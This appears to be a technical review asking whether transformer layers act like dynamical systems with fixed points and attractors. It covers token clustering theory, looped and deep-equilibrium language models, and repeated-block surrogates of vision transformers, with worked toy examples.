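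Liu and colleagues also compared how the loss falls with depth. If L layers each make an independent error of size 1/L, the total error is about 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so it falls as 1/L. In a network that approximates a smooth equation, the error per step is of order 1/L², and the same reasoning gives a loss that falls as 1/L³. They confirmed both predictions in small residual networks. The exponent approached 3 for networks that learned from a 128-layer network with identical layers, and was about 1 for those that learned from one with independent layers. A fit to about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3.

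This is weaker evidence against smooth dynamics than it seems. The small networks that learned a smooth transformation also had an exponent near 1 early in training, and they left this stage slowly if their targets were sharply peaked probabilities. Language model training usually stops while the loss is still falling, and many next-token distributions are sharply peaked. Liu and colleagues prefer the averaging explanation because they are interested in converged networks, but they accept that they cannot rigorously exclude other mechanisms.

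### More layers do not mean more time

If updates shrink as 1/N, where N is the number of layers, adding layers makes the steps finer but keeps the total time at 1. For example, the equation dx/ds = −x, followed from depth 0 to depth 1, leaves 36.8 per cent of the initial distance to 0. A network that takes 32 Euler steps leaves 36.2 per cent, and one that takes 32,000 steps leaves 36.8 per cent. Even in the limit of infinitely many layers, the flow ends at depth 1, so an attractor would still require inventing a continuation beyond that depth.

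Depth-dependent weights cause the same difficulty in a flow as in a stack of layers. Consider dx/ds = s − x. Freezing the rule at depth s gives a stable fixed point at x = s, which moves as depth increases. A path that starts at 0 reaches only 0.37 at depth 1, where the frozen fixed point is 1. If the equation is divided into N layers, the fixed point moves by d = 1/N per layer, and each layer multiplies distances by c = 1 − 1/N. More layers therefore mean smaller moves but weaker contraction per layer, and the earlier bound d/(1 − c) on the long-run lag is 1 for every N.

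A flow has ordinary fixed points if its velocity doesn't depend on depth. Constant weights achieve this, and so can a rapidly repeating pattern. In the earlier example, layer A has the update −x/2 and layer B has the update 1 − x/2. If both updates are multiplied by 0.1 and the pair is repeated many times, the state settles into alternating between 1.026 and 0.974 instead of 4/3 and 2/3. With still smaller steps, it follows the average rule dx/ds = (1 − x)/2, which has the fixed point 1. This fixed point exists because every stretch of the network contains the same mixture of layers. If the mixture changed with depth, the average rule would change too.

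### Tokens as particles on a sphere

The best-known attractor results for transformers come from a continuous model with constant weights. Rigollet (2025), in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, surveys them. Each token is a point x_i on the unit sphere, which stands in for the rescaling of vectors in a real model. In the simplest version there are no MLPs, there is one attention head, and the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. The tokens move according to

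dx_i/dt = P_i [ Σ_j w_ij x_j ], with w_ij = exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k exp(β⟨x_i, x_k⟩)

Here ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the inner product, which equals the cosine of the angle between the two tokens. P_i removes the part of the velocity that points along x_i, which keeps the token on the sphere. The parameter β controls how heavily each token's update weights tokens that point in a similar direction.

The main theorem applies to any finite number of tokens, at least three dimensions and any β ≥ 0. From almost every starting arrangement, all tokens converge to a single point as t goes to infinity. The proof uses the sum of exp(β⟨x_i, x_j⟩) over all pairs, which never decreases along a path, so every path approaches an arrangement at rest. All such arrangements except the fully clustered ones are saddles, and almost no starting arrangement leads to a saddle. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023)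 adds that convergence is exponential if there are at least as many dimensions as tokens.

The theorem concerns the tokens within one text. Any arrangement with all tokens at the same point on the sphere is at rest. The attractor is the set of all these arrangements, and the initial tokens determine which one the path approaches, so different texts can end in different states. The final state therefore preserves at most one direction. Causal attention, in which tokens see only earlier ones, can preserve even less. According to *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026), Karagodin and colleagues proved that if the value matrix is the identity, all tokens converge to the starting position of the first. Many language models begin every text with the same marker, so in this limit every text would end in the same state. A language model that behaved this way would have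 to stop long before the limit to be useful.

### Clusters that last a long time

How soon the tokens merge depends heavily on β. For two tokens at an angle γ, the equation reduces to

dγ/dt = −2 sin γ / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos γ)))

For β = 0, the angle between tokens that start 90 degrees apart shrinks to 1 degree in 4.7 units of time. For β = 9, this takes about 470 units, and after 32 units the angle is still more than 89 degrees. Tokens that start close together don't have this delay. With β = 9, if two pairs of tokens start 90 degrees apart and the tokens within each pair are 10 degrees apart, each pair merges within a few units, while the pairs remain separate for hundreds of units.

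Mathematicians call such a long-lived but temporary arrangement *metastable*. Rigollet writes that trained models and simulations typically show several clusters, and that this is desirable because a single cluster would destroy the information in the tokens. Metastable clusters aren't attractors in the classical sense, because the tokens eventually leave them. But for a network that stops after a few dozen layers, they may describe the final state better than the true attractor does.

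This prediction depends on how layers are converted to units of time. If each update is scaled by 1/L, the whole network covers one unit. If each layer instead moves a unit-length token by the full attention average, 32 layers correspond very roughly to 32 units. The two tokens stay apart in both cases when β = 9, but when β = 0 they are still 40 degrees apart after one unit and practically identical after 32.

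The number of tokens can also matter. Rigollet describes an arrangement of infinitely many tokens on a circle that may converge to several clusters if β is large. The result that all tokens end up in one cluster is therefore about finitely many tokens, and it may fail if their number goes to infinity before time does.

### Constant weights without rest

The simplest model uses the same weights at every layer, and those weights are unusually symmetric. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, keep the weights constant but allow other value matrices. Their tokens still approach limiting shapes, and the eigenvalues of the value matrix determine which kind. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* explains that the argument from a never-decreasing quantity needs a strong condition. On the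 sphere, the value matrix must be symmetric and equal to the product of the transposed query matrix and the key matrix, which training does not require.

Tokens can cluster and still never come to rest. In an exact example with three tokens on a circle, the value matrix is [1 −1; 1 1], and tokens that coincide move round the circle together at one radian per unit of time. The matrix has eigenvalues 1 ± i. The positive real part pulls nearby tokens together, shrinking small differences between them to about 0.2 per cent of their size during each full turn. The attractor is a cycle, but measuring the angles between tokens would show only that they had merged.

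Numerical experiments in the same work also give strong evidence of chaos in systems of three tokens. In a system of 60 tokens, 26 of the 40 computed Lyapunov exponents are above 0.01. The exponents are long-run average growth rates, and at 0.01 a small disturbance grows by only 38 per cent over 32 units of time. A system can therefore be chaotic in the classical sense and still amplify small disturbances only slightly over the depth of an ordinary network.

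### Random and depth-dependent weights

Changing the weights with depth can cancel clustering altogether. Take two tokens with β = 0, and let the value matrix be a number a(t) times the identity. The angle between them then satisfies

tan(γ(t)/2) = tan(γ(0)/2) · exp(−A(t))

where A(t) is the integral of a from 0 to t. If a is 1 in the first half of the network and −1 in the second, the tokens approach each other and then return to their original angle. They merge in the long run only if A(t) grows without limit. Negative values are realistic, because *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* finds that the largest eigenvalue of the value matrix is negative in some heads of a trained transformer.

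Theorists have started to include such changes, and the same work cites an analysis by Abella and colleagues that lets all the matrices in causal attention depend on time. But constant rules are still common, even in work that aims to understand real architectures. In *On Transformer Dynamics*, Latifi Jebelli (2026) describes a multilayer transformer as particles under a time-dependent law, then studies what a single constant law can express.

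In the stochastic limit that Fedorov and colleagues derive for random weights, two tokens either merge or move to opposite points of the sphere. The second outcome has probability zero in the deterministic equation, but with random value matrices it can have positive probability, depending on β and the number of dimensions. In simulations, more than two tokens can also form opposite groups. Koubbi and colleagues identify combinations of dimension, text length and β for which random weights produce less clustering.

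These results can use the limit of infinite time because the layers, though different, all come from the same probability distribution, and one can extend the network by drawing more. Training gives different layers different statistics, so there is no corresponding way to draw layer 33 of a trained 32-layer model. In the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues studied, for example, the first and last layers turn vectors far more than the middle ones do.

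### Clustering in trained models

The standard illustration of clustering in a trained model comes from ALBERT, which repeats one layer and so satisfies the assumption of constant weights. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the inner products between tokens in ALBERT XLarge at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. They shift steadily towards 1, the value for identical directions. But ALBERT XLarge normally has 24 layers, so the last two histograms show what happens when the model runs beyond its trained depth. They support the long-run prediction for a repeated layer, but provide little evidence about models with separate weights for each layer.

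*Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* reports an experiment with a 24-layer language model that had separate weights in each layer, constrained to satisfy the sign conditions of the paper's theory. The token vectors grew or shrank from layer to layer depending on the sign of one matrix, as the theory predicted. In the growing case, two-dimensional plots showed groups of tokens moving in similar directions, and these groups persisted in the deeper layers of a full model with MLPs and normalisation. GPT-2, whose weights were not constrained, showed similar groups.

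This is evidence that directional clusters also occur in models with separate layers, but the plots don't identify the cause. Vectors that point in different directions in the full space can line up in a two-dimensional projection. Cosine similarities computed in the full space avoid this problem, but they can still rise without attraction if the layers add the same vector to every token, as in the earlier example of growing length. To attribute clustering to attention, an experimenter would have to show that attention's updates reduce the differences between tokens, and compare this with the MLPs' effect on those differences.

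## Models that repeat the same layers

A weight-tied transformer applies the same layer, or the same block of layers, on every pass. With a fixed prompt, each pass applies the same map, so the textbook definitions of fixed points, attractors and basins apply. If the usual number of passes is too small to show where the state is heading, one can run more.

Let z be the residual stream of all tokens and x the embedded prompt. One pass computes F(z; x), and the next pass starts from the result. Many of these models feed x back in on every pass, which researchers call input injection. Input injection removes the earlier objection that convergence to a single state erases the input. For example, repeatedly applying the map z/2 + x converges to 2x from any starting value, and 2x still depends on the prompt. A model can therefore have a single attractor for each prompt and still give different answers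 to different prompts.

### Solving for the resting state

Weight-tied models often change their state less and less with each added layer. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, hypothesised that such models approach a fixed point, and built a model that solves for it directly:

z* = f(z*; x)

To make a prediction, the model uses Broyden's method to search for a zero of g(z) = f(z; x) − z, starting from z = 0. Broyden's method is a variant of Newton's method that updates an estimate of the inverse Jacobian at each step instead of recomputing the inverse. The solver stops when g is close enough to zero or it reaches its step limit. An output layer then turns z* into the prediction.

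Training requires the derivative of z* with respect to the weights θ. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dz*/dθ = J·dz*/dθ + B, and therefore dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹B

Here J is the derivative of f with respect to the state, and B is its derivative with respect to the weights with the state held fixed, both taken at z*. The implicit function theorem justifies this step if I − J is invertible, meaning J has no eigenvalue equal to 1. The result depends only on the solution, so training doesn't need to store the solver's steps. Bai and colleagues report that this reduces memory use by up to 88 per cent.

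If all eigenvalues of J lie inside the unit circle, the derivative also equals the series B + JB + J²B + …, where JᵏB is the effect of the weights in the pass k before the last, carried through the k passes that follow. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this series to reduce the computing resources that training needs.

The derivative can exist even if the fixed point is unstable. For example, if f(z; x) = 3z + x, the fixed point is −x/2, and the formula correctly gives its derivative with respect to x as −1/2. But each application of f triples the distance to this point. A root-finder can still reach it, so an equilibrium model may output a state that repeating the layer would never produce.

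Sharing weights does not guarantee that a fixed point exists, that there is only one, or that it is stable.

| Repeated map | Fixed points | Result of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| z + 1 | None | The state grows forever |
| tanh(2z) | −0.96, 0 and 0.96 | Positive states approach 0.96 and negative ones −0.96 |
| 1 − 2z | 1/3 | Any other state overshoots by more each time |
| 1 + z/2 | 2 | Every state approaches 2 |

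A contraction guarantees all three properties, by the Banach fixed-point theorem, but *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that contraction is hard to ensure in practice. Guaranteeing only that a fixed point exists is easier. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) describes an earlier design that does so by restricting the layer to a special class of functions called monotone operators. Normalisation at the end of a block can also be enough, because it confines the output to a bounded region. By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, though that point may be unstable.

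Some unstable fixed points become stable if each pass moves the state only part of the way to its new value. Moving halfway turns the map 1 − 2z into (1 − z)/2, which has the same fixed point, 1/3, but now each pass halves the distance to it. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that sufficiently strong damping of this kind works near a fixed point if every eigenvalue of J has a real part below 1. Damping cannot stabilize 3z + x, whose eigenvalue is 3.

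### Settling, cycling and drifting

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. Two opening layers embed the prompt, a block of four layers repeats, and two closing layers produce the prediction. The repeated block starts from a random state and receives the embedded prompt on every loop. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32.

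Geiping and colleagues then ran the model for 128 loops and followed the states of individual tokens. Many settled, at speeds that depended on the context. Others cycled, such as the state of the token "3" in a maths question about a three-egg omelette. A few drifted steadily in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call these "sliders" and suggest that the model could use them to count loops. The plots show only the six directions in which the states varied most, and the examples were selected, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

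*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) counted how often each pattern occurred across all tokens in the test set of GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Without a system prompt, about 0.02 per cent of Huginn's tokens failed to settle. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of cycles, the share rose to 0.14 per cent, and 2.8 per cent of the problems contained at least one such token. Replacing that prompt with the same number of padding tokens gave 0.05 per cent, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

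These percentages depend on a loose definition of settling. Blayney and colleagues counted a token as settled if its cosine similarity to its final state was at least 0.95 on 90 per cent of the loops. A similarity of 0.95 allows an angle of 18 degrees between the two states, so small cycles and slow drifts also counted as fixed points. They chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the percentages vary with them, although cycles and drifts remained rare under every setting they tried.

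Using the 128th state as the target has another problem, because the distance to it is zero at loop 128 whether or not the state has settled. The useful evidence is how early the distance becomes small and whether it stays small. Small steps can also mislead, since fifty steps of 1 per cent of the state's length, all in the same direction, move the state by half its length.

Geiping and colleagues also restarted the model from several random states and found the same fixed points, cycles and drifts. This is *path independence*, which *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022) defines as reaching the same limiting behaviour from any starting state, whether or not that behaviour is a fixed point. Two runs that reach the same cycle can still be at different points on it after 128 loops, so their outputs may differ.

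Even when the layers repeat, the update rule for a single token changes from one repetition to the next, because it depends on earlier tokens that are also changing. Huang and colleagues prove that if the earlier tokens converge and the token's own update is a contraction throughout, the token reaches the same state as it would if the earlier tokens had started at their final values. The rule changes for a while and then settles. Because the model repeats its layers, we can study this without inventing extra layers, as we would have to for an ordinary transformer.

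In Huginn, later tokens sometimes settle before earlier ones. This can happen if the later tokens depend little on the earlier ones that are still changing. Huang and colleagues count a token as settled once its state changes by less than 2 per cent in every remaining loop. They find a correlation of only 0.14 between a token's position and the number of loops it needs to settle.

### Why some looped models settle

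Blayney and colleagues compared four looped language models on 256 GSM8K problems. They ran each for 128 loops, far more than in training.

| Model | Parameters | Layers in the repeated block | Loops in training (fixed or average) | Prompt enters every loop | State over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles |
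| Parcae | 770 million | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

Ouro drifts even though Brouwer's theorem guarantees it at least one fixed point for each prompt, because it normalises its state after every loop. The repeated block doesn't bring the state to a fixed point within 128 loops. Ouro's change per loop also falls to a low level, so it would have looked settled from step size alone.

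Ouro differs from the other three in several ways, so we cannot tell the cause from the table. Blayney and colleagues therefore tested randomly initialised 12-layer blocks with and without input injection. Most types of normalisation gave stable fixed points with injection, though Ouro's did not, and none did without it. In one type without injection, the state kept growing in length, which made it seem to converge when they measured cosine similarity.

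They also trained versions of Parcae with 140 million parameters in which a single number, ρ, controls how much of the state passes directly to the next loop. Training used an average of 8 loops and at most 16. With ρ = 0.25, the state stayed stable when the model ran for longer. With ρ = 1, it kept growing and the predictions got worse. This is good evidence that ρ affects stability, but a value below 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in general, because the rest of the block matters too. For example, the toy layer x + (1 − x/2) passes on its whole state, yet its update halves the distance to 2.

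How well a looped model performs when run for extra loops depends on its training as well as its architecture. Huang and colleagues trained models with exactly five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by over 25 per cent when training had adjusted the weights by working backwards through all five loops, but by at most 2 per cent when it had worked back through only the last two. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that looped models typically perform best at one loop count and decline sharply beyond it.

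Such a decline does not prove that the state fails to converge. *Solve the Loop* (2026) shows that if the map contracts distances by a factor c near a fixed point, the distance left after T loops is at most cᵀ times the initial distance. If the contraction is weak, a model trained with a few loops can therefore produce its answers from states far from the fixed point. For example, the map 0.9z + x, started from 0, reaches 3.4x after four loops but settles at 10x. An output layer trained on the first value may give wrong answers when applied to the second.

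*Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) reaches this conclusion for small models trained with a fixed number of loops. Extra loops rotate the state slightly but consistently towards one that the output layer was not trained on, while the length of the state keeps growing. So the direction may converge even though the full state does not. The measurements cover only eight loops, so they are weaker evidence of a limit than the runs of 128 loops.

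A looped model computes new attention keys and values for each token on every loop. If a token's state has nearly settled, the keys and values from the last loop should work in place of the earlier ones. Replacing them is a practical test of settling that doesn't require a distance threshold. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this replacement barely changed Huginn's GSM8K accuracy but made Ouro's collapse. In their own 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained with a fixed number of loops and gradients through all of them, accuracy fell from 50.6 to 21.2 per cent. The test shows whether the states are close enough for the model's later computations, which is a weaker requirement than exact convergence.

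### Cycles as computation

A looped model can also compute without settling. In *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with one repeated layer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They read the answer after n loops for a string of n bits. The model trained on strings of up to 21 bits and was always right on test strings of 40 bits.

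On the alternating string 0101…, the state from which they read the answer nearly repeated every four loops, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. They grouped the states into four clusters and replaced the output layer with a table that gives an answer for each cluster. The table was always right on new alternating strings and about 93 per cent accurate on the 40-bit test set, so the four clusters capture most of the information needed to produce the answer.

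Kaissis and colleagues call the pattern a limit cycle, but its period could also come from the prompt. As one reads 0101… bit by bit, the number of 1s so far is even, odd, odd, even, and then the same four parities repeat. A model that processed one bit per loop would show this pattern without having a cycle that attracts nearby states. Because the layer repeats, one could test between these explanations by perturbing the state and by running the model for many loops after the last bit.

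Kaissis and colleagues also studied a looped chat model with 328 million parameters and estimated how much each loop contributes to the influence of training examples on its answers. The last loop usually contributed at least half, and earlier loops contributed progressively less, however many loops the model ran. They suggest that the model contains an implicit loop counter that identifies the last few loops. But if the repeated block receives no information about the total number of loops, the state after loop 3 is the same whether one loop follows or thirteen, so it cannot contain the number of loops remaining.

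Contraction explains the pattern without a loop counter. In the series B + JB + J²B + …, contributions from earlier loops pass through more Jacobians. If each Jacobian halves the contribution, the last loop contributes half of the total, the one before it a quarter, and so on, regardless of when the model stops.

### Borderline cases

A repeated block of several different layers has an ordinary fixed point if applying the whole block leaves some state unchanged. Blayney and colleagues prove that there is then a fixed point for every position in the block. If applying layer A and then layer B leaves z unchanged, then applying B and then A leaves A(z) unchanged. In the earlier example of alternating layers, the settled state is 4/3 before A and 2/3 before B. So individual layers can still make large updates in a settled loop, provided the updates cancel over each round.

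Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, studied models with several repeated blocks in sequence. Over training, the steps within a block became smaller and closer to right angles with one another, while the state moved further between blocks. Each block can have classical fixed points because it can run for more steps, but the model as a whole applies a sequence of different maps. Small steps at right angles don't by themselves establish convergence, since a state could take such steps while moving inwards, in a circle or outwards.

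*Universal Transformers* (2018) uses the same weights at every step but adds a signal for the step number each time. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes this signal as sinusoidal. Because the signal changes the update rule from step to step, the model is non-autonomous despite its shared weights. A simple analogue is the map that takes z to z/2 + sin(t) at step t. All its trajectories converge to a single path that keeps moving.

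A sinusoidal signal has a value for every whole number, including negative ones, while an ordinary transformer has weights only for its own layers. The model's formula therefore gives the infinite past that pullback attraction requires and the infinite future that forward attraction requires. But at steps outside the training range, the model may behave in ways unrelated to the trained computation. Geiping and colleagues tried giving their repeated block the step number and found that the resulting models could not extrapolate to more loops.

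ALBERT repeats one layer without a step signal and normally stops after a set number of layers. The classical definitions apply to its layer map, but sharing weights doesn't ensure that the state has settled by then. *ALBERT* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, describes its embeddings as "oscillating rather than converging". This is compatible with the histograms in which ALBERT's tokens increasingly line up, because tokens that have merged can keep moving together, as in the earlier three-token example.

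Weight sharing by itself is also a weak criterion, because Bai and colleagues show that any deep network can be rewritten as a wider weight-tied one. For a three-layer network with input x and layers f₁, f₂ and f₃, the state has three slots. Each pass puts f₁(x) in the first slot, f₂ of the first slot's previous value in the second, and f₃ of the second slot's previous value in the third. After three passes, the slots contain the outputs of the three original layers, and further passes change nothing. In this form, every ordinary transformer has a fixed point that attracts all starting states. But this fixed point is only a list of the network's layer outputs for that prompt, so it doesn't show whether the original residual stream was settling.

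### What carries over to separate layers

Over Ouro's first eight loops, each layer's attention patterns stayed very similar from one loop to the next, as they did in the models that settled. Running it for more loops showed that its patterns were drifting. An ordinary transformer that behaves similarly across its last few layers could be settling or drifting, and it has no further layers to run to find out which. Limits, basins and the difference between slow convergence and endless drift all depend on being able to keep running the model.

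Results about actual passes through the layers can carry over to an ordinary model, provided someone measures them again there. For example, Blayney and colleagues measured how evenly attention spreads over earlier tokens at each depth, and compared this profile in each looped model with that of an ordinary or single-pass counterpart. The average correlation was 0.89 for Retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. Ouro resembles an ordinary transformer in this respect more than Huginn does, even though Huginn settles and Ouro doesn't. Convergence in a looped model is therefore poor evidence that an ordinary model's layers would converge.

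Input injection is another reason for caution. A looped model can discard its starting state because it receives the prompt again on every loop, and Huginn's starting state is random, so it contains no information about the prompt anyway. An ordinary transformer receives the prompt only once, in its starting state, so discarding that state would also discard the prompt.

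## Whether separately trained layers act like a few repeated maps

Two layers with different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering an MLP's neurons changes its weight matrices but not its output. Two layers can also give the same outputs on the states that real inputs produce, even if their outputs differ on most possible states. If neighbouring layers of an ordinary transformer match on the states that real inputs produce, that stretch of the network is approximately autonomous, much like a model trained with shared weights.

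### The Block-Recurrent Hypothesis

Jacobs and colleagues call their hypothesis about vision transformers, introduced earlier, the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis. Let f_l(x) be a trained model's state after l layers, given the image x. The hypothesis holds with error ε if a few repeated blocks B_1, …, B_k satisfy this condition at every layer l:

average over images of |f_l(x) − B_k^(n_k) … B_1^(n_1)(x)| ≤ ε

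Here n_j is the number of times block j has run by layer l, so these numbers add up to l. The number of blocks must be much smaller than the number of layers, and the surrogate must take as much computation as the original. The surrogate must also match the original at every layer, which rules out one where a single block does all the computation. The definition sets no value for ε, and any network satisfies it if ε is large enough, so the question is how small an error a few blocks can achieve.

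Jacobs and colleagues choose the boundaries between blocks by computing the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at every pair of layers. An algorithm then divides the layers into k consecutive groups with the highest possible similarity inside each group. Their main test case is DINOv2-Base, a 12-layer image model that learned without labels. With two blocks, the groups are layers 1–7 and 8–12. With three, they are layers 1–7, 8–10 and 11–12, so the last block runs only twice. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, groups chosen this way often gave accuracy more than one standard deviation above that of random groups.

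Jacobs and colleagues train the surrogate, called Raptor, in two stages. They first train each block separately to predict the next state, both from the original model's true state and from the block's own previous output, and they phase out the first task over five epochs. They then connect the blocks and train the whole surrogate on its own outputs to match the original states at all 12 layers. To evaluate it, they train simple output layers on its final states.

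| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Depth-estimation error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, two blocks | 81.2 | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor, three blocks | 83.0 | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor, four blocks | 83.2 | 43.6 | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 80.9 | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base, the original | 84.5 | 47.5 | 0.578 |

Two blocks recover 96 per cent of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three recover 98 per cent. On the two tasks that need a prediction for every part of the image, even four blocks do worse than DINOv2-Small. The surrogate's states mostly have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees between them.

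The blocks also change slightly from step to step. A small network inside each block uses the layer number to rescale the attention update, the MLP update and the block's output. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this makes Raptor non-autonomous. Adding the rescaling partway through their series of improvements raised the three-block version's accuracy from 72.7 to 75.2 per cent, but they don't give the final accuracy without it. Even mild rescaling can move a fixed point. For example, multiplying the output of the toy layer 1 + x/2 by 1.1 moves its fixed point from 2 to about 2.4.

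### Matching states without matching dynamics

Two repeated maps can both reproduce every state that real inputs produce and still have different fixed points. Suppose a stack has three layers that each add 1, and all inputs lie between 0 and 0.5. Map P adds 1 to every number. Map Q adds 1 to numbers up to 2.5 and sends all larger numbers to 3.5. Applied three times, either map reproduces all the stack's states exactly. But P has no fixed point, while Q has an attractor at 3.5 whose basin is the whole number line. We couldn't tell from any amount of data from this stack which map is correct, because they differ only on numbers above 2.5, which the stack never passes to a layer.

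A second difficulty is that one map can act as several different layers. If the states entering layer 3 and layer 4 lie in separate regions, a single map can match layer 3 in the first region and layer 4 in the second. *Intrinsic Structure* observes that states follow a different distribution at each layer, because vectors grow longer with depth. The hypothesis is therefore nontrivial only because each block must be an ordinary transformer layer, which limits how many different layers it can match.

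A single transformer layer can still do different things when it is repeated. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained image models from scratch with one block repeated 12 times. At a width of 768, the model reached 77.9 per cent on ImageNet, against 78.9 per cent for a model with 12 separate layers, though at a width of 384 it trailed by about ten points. In the wider model, attention located the main object best around the middle steps and less well later, while classification kept improving. The same weights thus had different effects as the state changed, so one repeated block can be a good surrogate for seven layers even if those layers do different things.

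Jacobs and colleagues found that Raptor reconstructs the states of untrained networks better than those of trained ones. The layers of an untrained network have independent random weights, so they haven't learned a common function. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not enough to establish that training produced repeated computation. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that the block structure comes partly from the architecture and partly from training. The skip connection can't be the whole explanation, because removing it from an untrained network made reconstruction only slightly worse.

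They also varied *stochastic depth*, a training method that omits layers at random. As they raised the probability of omission, the layers' states became more similar, Raptor reconstructed them better, and both models classified more accurately. They excluded probabilities of 0.7 and above because training behaved abnormally. The experiment shows that a training choice can make a network easier to approximate with repeated blocks. But when a layer is omitted, the next one receives an earlier state than usual, so this training teaches layers to handle each other's inputs, which they could do while computing different functions.

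*A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* (Tomar, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repetition is needed by replacing each group of similar layers with one new transformer layer that runs once. With six layers, this version of DINOv2-Base reached 84.2 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 84.0 per cent for a six-block Raptor that does twice as much computation. With five layers, it scored 82.4 per cent to Raptor's 83.4. On segmentation, the six-layer version scored 42.9, Raptor 44.2 and the original model 47.3.

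Tomar and colleagues argue that repetition is too specific an interpretation, because different layers that each make a small update can produce the same similarity pattern. Their results only partly support this. Three steps that each halve the distance to 2 can also be replaced by one step that cuts it to an eighth, so a successful one-step replacement doesn't rule out repetition. But high classification accuracy can't be the main evidence for repetition, because a model without repetition also achieves it. Raptor's advantage on segmentation might come from following the original model's intermediate states more closely, or just from the additional computation.

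Jacobs and colleagues trained each version of Raptor from three random seeds, so a more direct test would be to run the blocks of all three for many extra steps. If they reached different resting states, or some didn't settle, the data would not have determined the attractor. One could also compare the Jacobians of Raptor and DINOv2 along the same paths, and compare how the two models respond to perturbed states that neither saw in training. Jacobs and colleagues report none of these tests.

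### Swapping layers in DINOv2

Similar states don't imply similar functions, since a layer that adds very little and one that adds a small but important feature can both leave the state nearly unchanged. Jacobs and colleagues therefore replaced one, two or three layers of DINOv2-Base with copies of other layers. Accuracy held up when the copy came from the same block as the layer it replaced and collapsed when it came from a different one. Unlike the surrogate, this test uses the original model's functions.

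The result has two possible explanations that don't involve a shared function. First, layers in the same block are usually closer together, so any gradual change with depth would make them better substitutes for each other. Comparing swaps over the same distance within a block and across a block boundary would test this. Second, the replaced layer may be unimportant, in which case performance would hold up with any substitute that does little damage. Skipping the layer would show whether this is so. If two layers compute the same function, replacing one with a copy of the other should hurt performance less than skipping it.

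### Evidence of attraction in DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues studied attraction in an original model rather than in the surrogate. By default they used DINOv2-Giant, a larger relative of the model that Raptor copies. They compared only the directions of token vectors, because the vectors grow longer with depth. Each token's similarity to its own final direction rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off near 1, which they interpret as a directional fixed point. As with Huginn, similarity to the final state has to reach 1 at the end, so only the levelling off is informative. The interpretation is least convincing for the class token, the extra token used for classification, because its direction is still changing sharply in the last layers and hasn't settled when the network ends.

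Jacobs and colleagues also plotted the paths of images from five ImageNet classes in a low-dimensional projection. The paths ended in compact regions that depended on the class, which they call basins. But a linear classifier can predict the class from DINOv2's final states with high accuracy, so these states have to differ by class even if nothing attracts them.

Jacobs and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding random noise to the state at one layer. On average, the perturbed direction turned back towards the original path, which they call self-correction. But they report only angles, and vectors grow in this model, so the effect of growing length described earlier could explain the result without any correction by the layers.

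They also give conflicting accounts of how the effect of noise on patch tokens, which represent parts of the image, varies with depth. According to the main text, noise changes the final direction less when it is added at later layers. According to a figure caption, noise changes it less when added at earlier layers. Only the caption's trend would indicate that the layers reduce perturbations, since early noise passes through more of them. The main text's trend could arise because noise of a given size turns a longer vector less.

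Other measurements fit the idea of separate stretches of depth better than the idea of attractors. For example, the speed at which directions change shifts abruptly near the block boundaries, and the updates become concentrated in about six directions in the last stretch. Updates can be concentrated in this way whether the states are approaching something or passing by it.

### Skipping, reordering and repeating layers in language models

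Researchers have run the same kinds of test on language models for longer. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the layers of Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, without further training. Skipping a middle layer or swapping it with its neighbour did little harm, but the model was much more sensitive to changes in the first and last few layers. They concluded that the middle layers use a common representation, so one layer can process the input that another would normally receive.

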